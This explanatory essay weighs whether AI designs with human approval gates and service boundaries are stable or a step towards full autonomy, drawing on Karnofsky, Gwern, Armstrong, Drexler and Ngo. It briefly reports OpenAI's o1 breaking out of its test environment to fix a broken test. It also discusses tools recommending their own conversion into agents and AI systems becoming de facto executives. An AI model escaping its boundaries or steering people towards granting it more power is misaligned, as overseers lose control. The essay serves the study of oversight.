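# Whether hybrid AI designs are stable or a step towards full autonomy

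## What a hybrid AI design is and what it would mean for one to be stable

A hybrid AI design is a system that combines AI services, assistants and agents, limits what each may do, and requires a person's approval at set points. It lies between AI that only gives advice and AI that pursues a goal with no human involvement. People who study AI disagree about whether this middle position can last. Some expect the approvals to disappear and the parts to merge as AI improves, making hybrids a stage on the way to full autonomy. Others expect hybrids to remain the normal way of using AI. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because different writers use words such as "approval" and "stable" to mean different things.

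### An invoice system and its parts

A company that buys from several hundred suppliers might use three AI systems to pay them. One system reads incoming invoices and records each supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the due date. It is a *service*: an AI system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time. The term comes from Eric Drexler's 2019 model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which describes general AI as a growing collection of such services rather than one agent. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, contrasts a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

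When a supplier asks where its payment is, another system drafts a reply, and a clerk edits the draft and decides whether to send it. That system is an *assistant*, meaning it works with a person turn by turn and leaves the decisions to them.

The remaining system matches each invoice record to a purchase order, queries mismatches, picks a payment date and instructs the bank. It is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the term more broadly, counting even a copilot that waits for its user's command as an agent at the lowest of five levels of autonomy. If the payment system only listed recommended transfers and a clerk made each one, it would be *tool AI*, which informs or advises and leaves every action to a human.

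For any payment above 10,000 euros, the agent has to stop until the finance manager agrees. This is a *human gate*, a point at which the system cannot proceed until a person approves. Such gates are common, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, gives payments above a predefined amount as a standard example of a step that needs approval. IMDA also reports that most agent deployments in companies are "hybrid systems", but by this it means systems that combine fixed rules with some autonomy, a weaker condition than the one used here.

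The system also has *service boundaries*, which limit a component's task, data, permissions or contact with other components. The invoice reader has no connection to the bank, and the payment agent cannot edit a supplier's account number. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) divide what a computational actor may do into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and point out that ordinary access control covers only data access. IMDA prefers to enforce boundaries through limits built into the tools rather than instructions in a prompt, because an agent cannot call a tool it has no access to but might fail to follow an instruction.

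A developer can build a hybrid around a very capable model. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. They describe how one model with the same tools could operate at each of five levels of autonomy, with the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The payment agent is at the approver level, where an agent turns to its user only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. At the observer level, which is what "full autonomy" means in this debate, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. This argument does not settle whether developers will keep wanting to build hybrids around very capable models.

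### In, on and over the loop

The finance manager's role is usually called "human in the loop", but the term is loose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe it as an approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. By that description, a contractor who labelled old invoices for training would count as a human in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the metaphor hides what the human does and achieves, and lets writers present a system as favourably as possible.

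A narrower vocabulary avoids most of the trouble:

- A person *in the loop* approves each act. The finance manager who releases each large payment is in the loop.
- A person *on the loop* monitors and can intervene. The manager would be on the loop if payments went out by themselves while she watched a live list and could freeze any of them.
- A person *over the loop* sets aims and reviews results, as a finance director does who fixes the monthly budget and reads the audit. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a 2019 European Union term, "human-in-command", for something close to this.

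The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the manager is in the loop, no large payment leaves the company, whereas if the manager is on the loop, all of them do. Baum and Laux build a taxonomy on this difference, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review chatbot answers to students, adopts. In their terms, the person in the loop is *constitutive* because the process produces no output without her, and the person on the loop is *corrective* because she stands outside the process and can change its output. They conclude that only the corrective role is oversight proper, so a system can have a gate that someone routinely approves and still have no oversight.

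### What can happen to a human gate

Suppose the company changes its invoice system over several years. Four different things can happen to the manager's approval.

| Fate of the gate | In the invoice system | What stops a wrong large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The agent pays invoices of any size | Only the agent's own accuracy |
| Nominal gate | The manager still clicks "approve" but almost never changes the outcome | The agent's accuracy, in practice |
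| Machine check | An automated review releases or blocks each payment in the manager's place | The quality of that review |
| Move upwards | The manager approves a monthly payment plan, sets a goal, or audits a sample afterwards | The limits in the plan, or recovery after the audit |

Real systems mix them. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Human approval has thus moved from single actions to the whole monthly run. A less obvious shift of this kind occurs in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent gives its engineers. A user's approval for editing files lasts for one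 session, and approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so one click covers later actions that the user has not seen. If a later command looks suspicious, an automated monitor can send it back to the user for fresh approval.

A gate at a higher level does not have to replace the one below it. In the radiology example of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), three parties hold some control at the same time: a radiologist overrides a single AI output, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend its use.

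The four fates explain why two competent observers can watch the same change and disagree about whether the design survived. Suppose the company has the manager sign a monthly plan instead of approving each payment. An observer who counts approvals sees them fall from hundreds to twelve a year and concludes that the hybrid is dissolving. An observer who asks who can commit the company's money finds the same manager as before and concludes that the hybrid is intact. With a nominal gate, they reach the opposite conclusions, because the number of approvals hasn't changed but the manager no longer influences what the company pays. Both observers have the facts right but are tracking different things, so a claim that hybrids last, or don't, is hard to assess until its author says which of those things is supposed to last.

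Influence is the better thing to track when judging stability. By that measure, a human gate is lost if it is removed or becomes nominal. It is also lost at any point where a machine check replaces it, even if the machine catches more errors than the manager did. Moving the human gate to a higher level counts as survival if the person there understands enough to refuse and sometimes does refuse.

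### Three senses of "stable"

Here, a design is stable if the people who run it have no sufficient reason to remove its human gates and service boundaries, even as AI improves. Writers on the subject often use the word to mean only part of this, or something else.

One meaning comes from game theory: nobody gains by deviating alone. Let *u*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be a company's payoff when it does *x*, its rivals do *y*, and AI has capability *a*. Write K for keeping the gates and boundaries and D for dropping them. The hybrid is an equilibrium if

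*u*(K, K; *a*) ≥ *u*(D, K; *a*).

The payoff has to cover everything the company cares about, including fines, insurance premiums, lost customers, wages and delay. The condition is also weaker than it may look, because it can hold even when *u*(D, D; *a*) ≥ *u*(K, D; *a*). In that case universal hybrids and universal autonomy are both equilibria, and once the whole industry has dropped its gates, no company gains by restoring its own alone.

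In a more demanding sense, a design is stable if it survives further gains in capability, so that the inequality holds at today's *a* and at every higher value. A common measure of *a* is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would take) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Whether a gate meets this standard depends on why it is there. Feng and colleagues propose a test for the minimum human involvement that a task needs. Evaluators run an agent without any user involvement, and if it misses a set success threshold, they add involvement level by level until it succeeds. A gate that the company keeps only because the agent misreads invoices will lose its purpose as that minimum falls. Better models won't remove a gate that exists because the bank's contract requires a manager's signature.

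In the third sense, a hybrid design is stable if it lasts long enough for some purpose, which the claim has to specify. Five years might cover the life of the company's software but be too short for a legislature to decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A hybrid that fails the capability test in principle can still last for decades if progress is slow or habits are strong, and someone who cares about the coming decade may reasonably call it stable.

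The opposing claim, that hybrids are a step towards full autonomy, requires that changes run mostly towards fewer gates and weaker boundaries, and that some mechanism keeps driving these changes until no gates or boundaries remain. A trend alone establishes neither. If the share of payments that the manager reviews falls for three years in a row, the company may be on its way to reviewing none, or it may have automated the easy invoices and be about to stop. We can tell these cases apart if we know the mechanism, because it implies where the change ends. If cost drives the change, for example, it should stop wherever a review saves more than it costs.

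Numbered scales of autonomy can make a hybrid design look like a step towards full autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as general capability advances. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues take a different view in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Two of them had published a five-level maturity model of autonomous software engineering in 2025, but after interviewing eighteen senior practitioners, the team decided that a single axis concealed more than it revealed. They replaced it with eight dimensions on which higher levels are not inherently better. Their interviewees included an architect of driver-assistance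 systems who works to a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a ministry official whose colleagues use generative AI daily (94% of them) although the policies for it are still unwritten. The interviews are good evidence that organisations occupy different positions on these dimensions for different reasons, but because they cover only two months in 2026, they cannot show whether those positions will converge.

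### Two hard cases

If the finance manager approves every payment within one second, the human gate still exists, since no large payment leaves without her click. But the gate is only nominal if she would not stop a wrong payment. One second may be enough to check an electricity bill that looks like last month's, but it is almost certainly too short for her to catch a wrong payment on a large and unusual invoice. IMDA suggests that companies track both response times and the rate at which humans reject or modify what the agent does, and treats low values as possible signs of rubber-stamping. However, a careful manager would also reject few payments if the agent were nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues describe the approver's job as judging each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Fatigue makes this harder, and so does automation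 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Discussions of "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, give a similar answer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, require that humans can understand the system's decisions, intervene in them and answer for them. The manager who approves each payment in one second can intervene and will answer for the payments, but she does not understand them. Her approval still has some use, because it fixes who is responsible and payments stop if she is away, but the company has to wait for it.

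The other case is an agent that can do anything except spend money. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act. This agent has nearly the largest possible action-space and full autonomy inside it, with one service boundary. If it can ask a person to pay for things, it also has one human gate, which makes it a hybrid by definition. But that doesn't mean the person controls much of what it does. The agent could accept a supplier's terms by email, which would create a debt. It could also change the account number in the supplier's file, so that the next payment the manager approves goes to the wrong place. Banning one kind of act limits an agent only to the extent that it can't get the same result in other ways. Feng and colleagues make a related point about approval, that when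 a user can let an agent earn revenue with a simple click, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no click. So although the no-spending agent is a hybrid, it is close to fully autonomous in effect. The payment agent in the invoice company has a far smaller action-space, so the manager's approval controls more of what it can do.

### The two positions

Those who see hybrids as a waypoint hold that human gates exist mainly because AI is not yet good enough to do without them. As AI improves, each approval catches fewer errors and delays more work. Companies that drop approvals become faster and cheaper, and their rivals follow. Employees who are tired of clicking through approvals also drop them for convenience. General-purpose models make it simpler to run one agent than to maintain boundaries between several services. An older version of the argument holds that tool AI comes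 under pressure to become an agent because agents are more useful. Where human gates formally remain, those who hold this position expect most of them to be nominal.

People who think hybrids are stable argue that the main reasons for requiring human approval do not depend on AI being weak. Somebody has to be liable for a payment, a diagnosis or a dismissal, and regulators can require that a person decides. The harm from a rare failure can outweigh the savings from skipping approvals. People and institutions that hold authority also generally want to keep it. Drexler argues in his CAIS model that bounded services can together do what a single general agent would do, so keeping them separate need not reduce capability. Those who expect hybrids to last can accept that most routine approvals will disappear or be replaced by approval of plans and budgets. They expect humans to keep the decisions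 that commit an organisation's money or put someone's rights or safety at stake.

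## The argument that tools are pushed to become agents

People who expect human approval gates to disappear often draw on an older dispute about tool AI, the design in which a person carries out every action. Advocates of tool AI thought it would be the normal and safer form of very capable systems. Critics replied that it would not last, because people who let AI act would get more from it than people who only took its advice. If the critics are right, the same pressure might remove the gates in a hybrid. But a hybrid already lets AI act, so we can't infer what will happen to its gates from the defeat of tool AI alone.

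### Karnofsky's proposal

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on making superhuman AI safe. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. The software scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings to get another.

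Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the last of two steps:

1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given the existing data *D*.
2. A tool displays *A* to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent executes *A*.

If programmers can separate scoring possible actions from executing one, they can write code that displays the highest-scoring action and leave out the code that executes it. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software, and he concluded that tool AI should be "our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work". He was less confident that intelligence itself divides into these two steps.

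Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool may need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. In the part of his essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he replied that a tool could propose how to gather data, and that developers could let it skip particular human reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. So the best-known advocate of tool AI already expected developers to remove some human reviews, one domain at a time, as evidence of reliability came in.

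A year earlier, Karnofsky had debated the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, an edited record of their call and emails, Tallinn argued that a powerful predictive tool is inherently unstable. Anyone could write a short "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best next action and carries out each answer, and the two together would be an agent. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. Tallinn also expected groups with rival tools to come under enormous pressure to cut the time each tool spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this too but thought it hardly mattered, because the first group to have such a system would gain a decisive lead. He argued that even a greedy owner would have the system display its plans, since letting it loose would endanger the owner too. This reply depends heavily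 on the lead, because an owner with several evenly matched competitors may feel unable to take the time to read the plans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky later in 2012. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 LessWrong post, summarises his main points, which were that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously how people should or will develop AI. As evidence of how people develop software, Yudkowsky noted that computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without asking their users. He thought developers build in human advice mainly where people can do something that software can't yet do, because such advice is otherwise too burdensome or adds too little.

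He also doubted that displaying a plan gives the user much control. Suppose a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No one can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. A person's approval is only a nominal check unless they first have the protein made and tested.

### Gwern's argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made the fullest case against tool AI. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech, since most of the pressure comes from people who build, buy and compete with AI. The argument has five premises:

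1. People want outcomes rather than advice. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are only a means to that.
2. A human step limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the AI becomes.
3. As AI improves, the person corrects fewer mistakes and may add some. Drivers who follow satellite navigation, for example, lose the skill they would need to question it.
4. Learning to act also makes AI better at inference, so an agent will end up giving better advice than a tool.
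5. People and organisations that drop the human step outcompete those that keep it.

Gwern concludes that tool AI is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because users of agents have the advantage both in acting and in intelligence.

The economic premises were already familiar when Gwern wrote. The claim about inference is more original, and Gwern supports it with what the essay calls a trivial proof. Let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation and a tool may only output information. Let *A* be the set open to an agent. An agent can always decline to act, so every policy in *T* is also in *A*. For any measure of value *V*, it follows that

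max *V*(π) over π in *A* ≥ max *V*(π) over π in *T*.

Gwern offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration. Gwern also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

Gwern collects examples of "actions" at every level of machine learning. Within a single computation, an attention mechanism lets a neural network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and adaptive computation lets it spend longer on hard questions. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next and how large an adjustment to make after each batch.

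The gains can be largest when a system chooses its own data, a method called active learning. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within one part in a thousand. With random examples, it needs about a thousand. If it can pick each example to halve the remaining interval, it needs about ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More generally, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a result Gwern cites for a toy problem of this kind.

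Other examples involve acting on an environment. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its choices. The work's lead author said this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

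Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is really a tool. When enough drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic that the software then measures. Google presumably keeps whichever version of the product brings in more use and revenue. Gwern calls it a "secret agent", designed as a tool but acting on the world through its users. Each driver can still refuse a route, but many follow it blindly, so in practice these drivers are only a nominal check on the software.

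Gwern accepts that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", even though the pressure to adopt them will remain. A hybrid could therefore be permanently stable despite constant pressure, if the reasons against adopting agents were always stronger. Showing that hybrids are a step towards full autonomy would require an argument that the pressure eventually becomes stronger than those reasons. Gwern thinks that the gain from replacing a human grows as AI improves, but does not argue that law and fear of disaster will weaken.

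### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason in *Tools want to become agents*. He argues that a tool may itself recommend being made into an agent. Suppose the finance manager of the invoice company asks a tool for the cheapest way to pay suppliers on time. A good plan makes the best use of everything the company has, including the tool, which could send payments faster and more cheaply than the clerks. The best plan may therefore be to connect the tool to the bank and give it the goal of paying suppliers. This plan becomes better as the tool becomes more capable.

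The plan can be less explicit. Armstrong mentions complicated plans that turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, and arrangements in which people often consult the tool and always follow its advice.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would stop, and that creating an agent would break the instruction. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He is right, but somebody then has to adopt the plan. If the manager can see that the plan would connect the tool to the bank, she can refuse. She is less likely to catch the indirect versions, because they may contain nothing that looks like a request for more power.

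Armstrong presents the argument as somewhat weak. He told commenters that it certainly holds in a toy example and that the question was how far it generalises. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. This could happen through a series of reasonable decisions by people who never look at their combined effect, without any ingenious plan from the AI.

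### How well the premises hold

The claim that people want outcomes holds for most driving and bill-paying, but not where people value making the choice themselves. A couple naming a child do not want someone else to pick the name, even an ideal one, and voters would not accept a council picked by software, however well it matched their opinions. The finance manager may be glad to have bills paid automatically but still want to decide which supplier waits when cash is short. People also find out what they want by looking at options. Karnofsky's driver sees a route, dislikes it and changes the settings, which is harder in a car that has already set off. It is hard to say how common these exceptions are, since people also delegate many choices they claim to care about.

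A human step slows a process only if the rest of the process has to wait for it, and the wait matters only if delay does harm. A payment due in thirty days can wait an hour for a manager's approval without any loss, but a trading algorithm could lose its entire advantage in far less time.

The claim that people add less as AI improves is plausible if we only count errors. If the payment agent makes fewer mistakes, the manager has fewer to catch, and at some point she may block more correct payments than wrong ones. But some errors do more damage than others. Holding up ten correct payments for an afternoon may do less damage than releasing one fraudulent payment of 200,000 euros. Her approval may also serve a purpose other than catching errors, such as establishing who is responsible.

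Gwern's remarks about lost skill are better evidence that approval steps become a formality than that organisations remove them. Gwern observes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A company can keep such a formality for years because nobody has reviewed the procedure or because it protects someone from blame.

The premise about learning supports the argument less than it seems to. A neural network doesn't need a manager's approval for where it directs its attention or which examples it trains on. Most of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside a computer, and a developer can let a system take those actions freely and then deploy it as a tool. For example, a program that became superhuman at Go through self-play can still be used only to show a human player the move it rates highest.

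GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, makes the premise harder to assess because it acquired broad abilities by predicting text from a fixed collection, without acting on anything. Gwern notes how well it could imitate agents and replies that learning by imitation is also a form of reinforcement learning. Such a broad definition makes the premise very hard to refute, but the premise then no longer distinguishes agents from tools, since GPT-3 would count as having learned to act even though it only produced text.

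If a system can learn only from real transactions, a company that lets its agent act freely may collect experience faster than a cautious rival. But human approval also produces data. Each time the manager rejects a payment, she labels a mistake that the company can train on. The value of these labels depends on how carefully she checks, and Gwern notes that human raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers.

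The superset proof is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a company has to choose between the systems that training has produced. A tool with no access to the bank cannot send a wrong payment, but a company that gives an agent access relies on the agent having learned which payments not to send. If *V* includes the cost of wrong payments, a real agent can be worth less than a real tool, even though the best agent is worth at least as much as the best tool. Gwern's condition about sufficient data covers this case in principle, but a rare disaster provides little data from which an agent could learn to avoid it.

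The same proof also supports designing agents that can consult people. An agent that can ask the manager for advice can always choose not to, so at its best it does at least as well as an agent that cannot ask. The proof does count against compulsory approval, which removes the agent's option of going ahead without approval. People who require approval usually do so because they don't trust the agent to judge when it should ask.

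As Gwern says, some people will always choose agents, and that is enough for ungated agents to exist somewhere. But gates will disappear across an industry only if the companies that drop them come out ahead after fines, compensation and lost customers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes an earlier step in the economic argument, holding that bounded services can compete with general agents.

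### From useful agents to missing gates

Even if all five premises were true, they would mainly show that agents beat tools. Gwern argues against a design in which humans approve and execute every action. The invoice company already uses an agent to make payments, and a person approves only the largest ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company makes 600 payments a month. With tool AI, a clerk spends four minutes checking and sending each one, or 40 hours in total. With the hybrid, the agent sends the payments and the manager spends four minutes on each of the 30 that exceed 10,000 euros, or two hours in total. Moving from the tool to the hybrid therefore removes most of the labour cost that counted against the tool, saving 38 hours a month, while dropping the manager's check would save only two more.

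The comparison changes if delay is the main problem. The 30 large payments still have to wait for the manager, and if other work depends on them, the hybrid may be hardly faster than the tool.

The argument that human gates will disappear because agents are more useful than tools needs the further premise that, for every remaining gate, AI will at some point become capable enough that the people in charge gain more from removing the gate than they lose.

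Practitioners do sometimes behave as this premise would predict. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post described writing programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky's remark about skipping reviews that have proved themselves follows the same pattern. In both cases, human approval is required only until there is a good enough record. That makes sense for approvals meant to catch errors in frequent tasks, where a record can build up. It gives no reason to expect people to stop providing a signature that the bank requires, or to stop approving decisions so unusual that the system never builds up a record on them. The administrator also expected people in that job to keep one check, by applying any improvements to a self-improving system themselves, one at a time.

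The argument needs a further premise to show that AI will become fully autonomous. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on LessWrong, endorses Gwern's arguments and adds that humanity collectively stopping short of fully agentic AI is implausible. The essay uses "agency" to mean pursuing long-range goals and making new plans to achieve them. A system could have this ability in full and still need a signature before it spends any money.

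In one respect, though, a hybrid is easier than a tool to make fully autonomous. Somebody would have to write Tallinn's master program and connect it. The payment agent is already connected to the bank, so the company can remove the manager's approval step with no engineering beyond changing one setting.

### What had happened by 2026

Karnofsky's default picture has been a poor forecast. In 2011 he told Tallinn that hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but companies now sell rides in cars that plan a route and drive it. AI laboratories also train their models to act and sell the results as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they do this because it makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed to one side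 of the debate, but hardly anyone disputes this point.

Gwern's premise about learning fits the order of events less well. When the 2023 LessWrong post about whose prediction had done better came out, the best-known AI systems were chatbots that mostly answered questions. AI systems had therefore gained a good deal of general ability before they gained much ability to act.

If Anyone Builds It also makes a stronger claim, that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Such behaviour threatens service boundaries more directly than it threatens approvals, because an agent can get round a boundary without anyone having decided to remove it. The o1 episode shows that a boundary can fail, but not that the people responsible would then give up on boundaries,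 since they might equally build a stronger one.

Many of the agents on sale have human gates, including Tencent's coding agent and Terminal 3's payroll agent, so the success of agents does not settle what will happen to those gates. We would expect to see such products in 2026 whether hybrids are a waypoint or will last. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner still lists whether AIs will remain merely tools among the field's main disagreements. What companies do with the gates on agents they already use, as the underlying models improve, is better evidence about hybrids.

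## The argument that humans can keep the main decisions and still compete

Gwern argued that organisations that keep a human step generally lose to those that drop it. Drexler accepts this for fast decisions but denies it for those that set an organisation's direction. If he is right, a company could drop most human approvals to stay competitive and still keep the few that matter most.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

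Drexler's 2019 report looked at how people develop AI and what they use it for, whereas earlier studies of superintelligence typically imagined a single agent pursuing a goal. In his Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, researchers produce techniques, developers use them to build systems for particular tasks, and those systems deliver results to users. AI takes over more of the work at every stage, including the development of new services. This makes the collection of services general, because when no existing service can do a task, people can have a new one built. Some of the resulting systems are agents, but progress does not depend on them.

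One of his examples is engineering design. A conversational system discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the discussion into a technical specification. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that pass screening may then go into use, and experience with them informs later designs. None of these components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some general state of the world.

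Critics doubt that separate services can match one general system. Even if they are right, the argument that humans can keep the main decisions and still compete could still hold, because a person can choose among proposals from a single model.

### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler first accepts much of the case against him. He expects competition to drive people to let AI decide wherever it makes better decisions than they do, counting both speed and quality. His examples include steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading, and he calls such decisions tactical.

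He thinks strategic decisions are different, for these reasons:

1. A strategy guides actions over a long time, so its quality matters more than how fast someone chose it.
2. The stakes are higher, and it is often unclear what would count as the best result.
3. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, so people can use its ability without giving it the final say.
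4. A strategy that people approved slowly can contain fast responses to events.
5. Senior people will probably keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

The argument depends mostly on the third reason. Gwern, in arguing against tool AI, treats the human step as a loss of capability, whereas Drexler separates the quality of a plan from the authority to adopt it. A company can use the best available planning system and still require a person to approve a plan before adopting it.

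The fourth reason is that people can decide in advance how an AI should respond to an emergency. Suppose the chief executive of the invoice company spends a week considering a rule, then approves it. The rule tells the payment agent to hold every payment that is not yet due if the bank cuts the company's credit. The agent can then act within seconds of the bank's notice. The human gate has moved up from individual payments to the rule. Drexler thinks few events will be both too surprising for any such rule and too urgent for any human choice. Even then, he suggests, a leader could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice".

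A leader who picks by instinct, in a minute, from a list that an AI system wrote still has the authority to decide, but she has lost much of her influence over the decision. She saves time by not examining the options. She may well pick a good one, but if they all share a flaw, she is unlikely to notice it.

The claim about senior people is plausible, but it applies to fewer approval gates than one might expect. A chief executive who guards her own authority has no similar reason to guard the finance manager's, and she may be glad to replace his approvals with an agent that reports to her. Drexler also limits his argument to cases where people lack high confidence that AI will consistently choose as they would want. Without that confidence, he argues, handing over increasingly important decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. A long record of good advice from AI would make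 people more confident, so this part of the argument gets weaker as AI becomes more trustworthy.

### Oversight that does not slow the work

Some of the pressure to remove people comes from AI research itself, where each improvement can speed up the next. Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved. Participation means acting inside the research cycle, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching the process so that someone can step in. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the cycle, so a laboratory can drop participation to gain speed and keep the other two.

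This keeps human oversight by giving up some gates, the points where work must wait for human approval. A person who monitors the work while it continues is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". If a laboratory makes the next stage wait for that person's verdict, it restores both the gate and the delay. Drexler also limits the argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods. He says applications that directly affect the world raise different problems, so the argument does not cover an agent that makes payments.

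He argues that in applications, oversight is part of the product. A design service exists to give people what they want, and like Karnofsky's driver, they often learn what that is by seeing a proposal they dislike. A client who rejects a kitchen because the sink faces a wall has supplied a requirement nobody had written down. This is a good reason to expect people to stay involved wherever their wishes are part of the specification. It applies much less to an electricity bill, where the only question is whether the amount is correct.

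### Ngo's chief executive

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objected that even strategic decisions would not stay with people. He imagines a chief executive who takes strategic advice from one AI system while another carries it out. He argues that once she can improve neither the advice nor the execution, there is no reason to have her. In his scenario, the narrow systems then merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, reports that Drexler agrees this outcome would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

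Suppose an AI system gives the chief executive of the invoice company three plans each quarter and recommends one, and she accepts the recommended plan every time for five years. If her job is to catch mistakes, twenty acceptances in a row suggest that the company gets little from her review. But her record doesn't show what the system would have proposed if nobody were going to read its plans. If a developer trains the system on her reactions, it proposes plans she would accept, and she influences the company's decisions because the system has learned to avoid plans she would reject.

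Besides catching mistakes, the executive may also settle questions that the analysis leaves open. One plan might earn 5 million euros and close a warehouse with eighty jobs, while another earns 4 million and keeps it open. Neither is better on both counts. Drexler wants AI advisers to offer sets of options like this, leaving out any option that another beats in every respect. When the executive picks one, she does not improve on the analysis, which Ngo's test requires, but she does decide whether keeping the warehouse open is worth a million euros. Chess leaves no such question open, because everyone agrees on what winning means, and a person who overrules a strong program will usually make the move worse.

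Ngo's example of shareholder value makes a company look more like chess. Owners who care only about their returns may see the executive's hesitation over the warehouse as a defect. They would still have to decide how much risk to take and over how many years, but they could write that down once and stop consulting her. So the disagreement depends largely on how completely people can state their aims in advance. If they can do so completely, Ngo's conclusion is hard to avoid for any executive who doesn't help carry out the plans. But if people find out what they want by looking at actual plans, someone has to keep reviewing those plans.

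Some of Drexler's own proposals would move the boundary between human and AI decisions in Ngo's direction. He expects developers to build models that predict human approval, and suggests that a service should ask for advice when people are likely to be concerned and their approval is uncertain. After the executive had accepted twenty similar proposals, such a model would predict with fair confidence that she would accept the next. The service would then refer fewer familiar choices to her, leaving her mainly with those unlike any she had decided before. That might be a sensible use of her time, but she would have less recent practice when she faced the hardest decisions.

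*A model of the final phase*, a short forum post, proposes that AI systems will become the real chief executives of the companies that own them, because human leaders consult them on more and more matters. This route is easier than Ngo's, since nobody has to dismiss the human executive. She keeps her title and salary, and her approval becomes nominal. The post is speculation and offers no evidence beyond the remark that such leaders are surely consulting AI already. One reader replies that current AI lacks the long-term coherence, persuasiveness and experience the role requires. AI may acquire these abilities, but somebody would still have to grant it the right to commit the company's money.

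In Ngo's case, that would be the board or the owners. They fit Drexler's exception because they are more powerful people who can remove an executive against her will. If they replace her with an AI system, a human gate disappears, but humans may still control the company because they set the goal and can withdraw it. How much control they have depends on whether they understand enough of what the system does to use that power before the damage is done.

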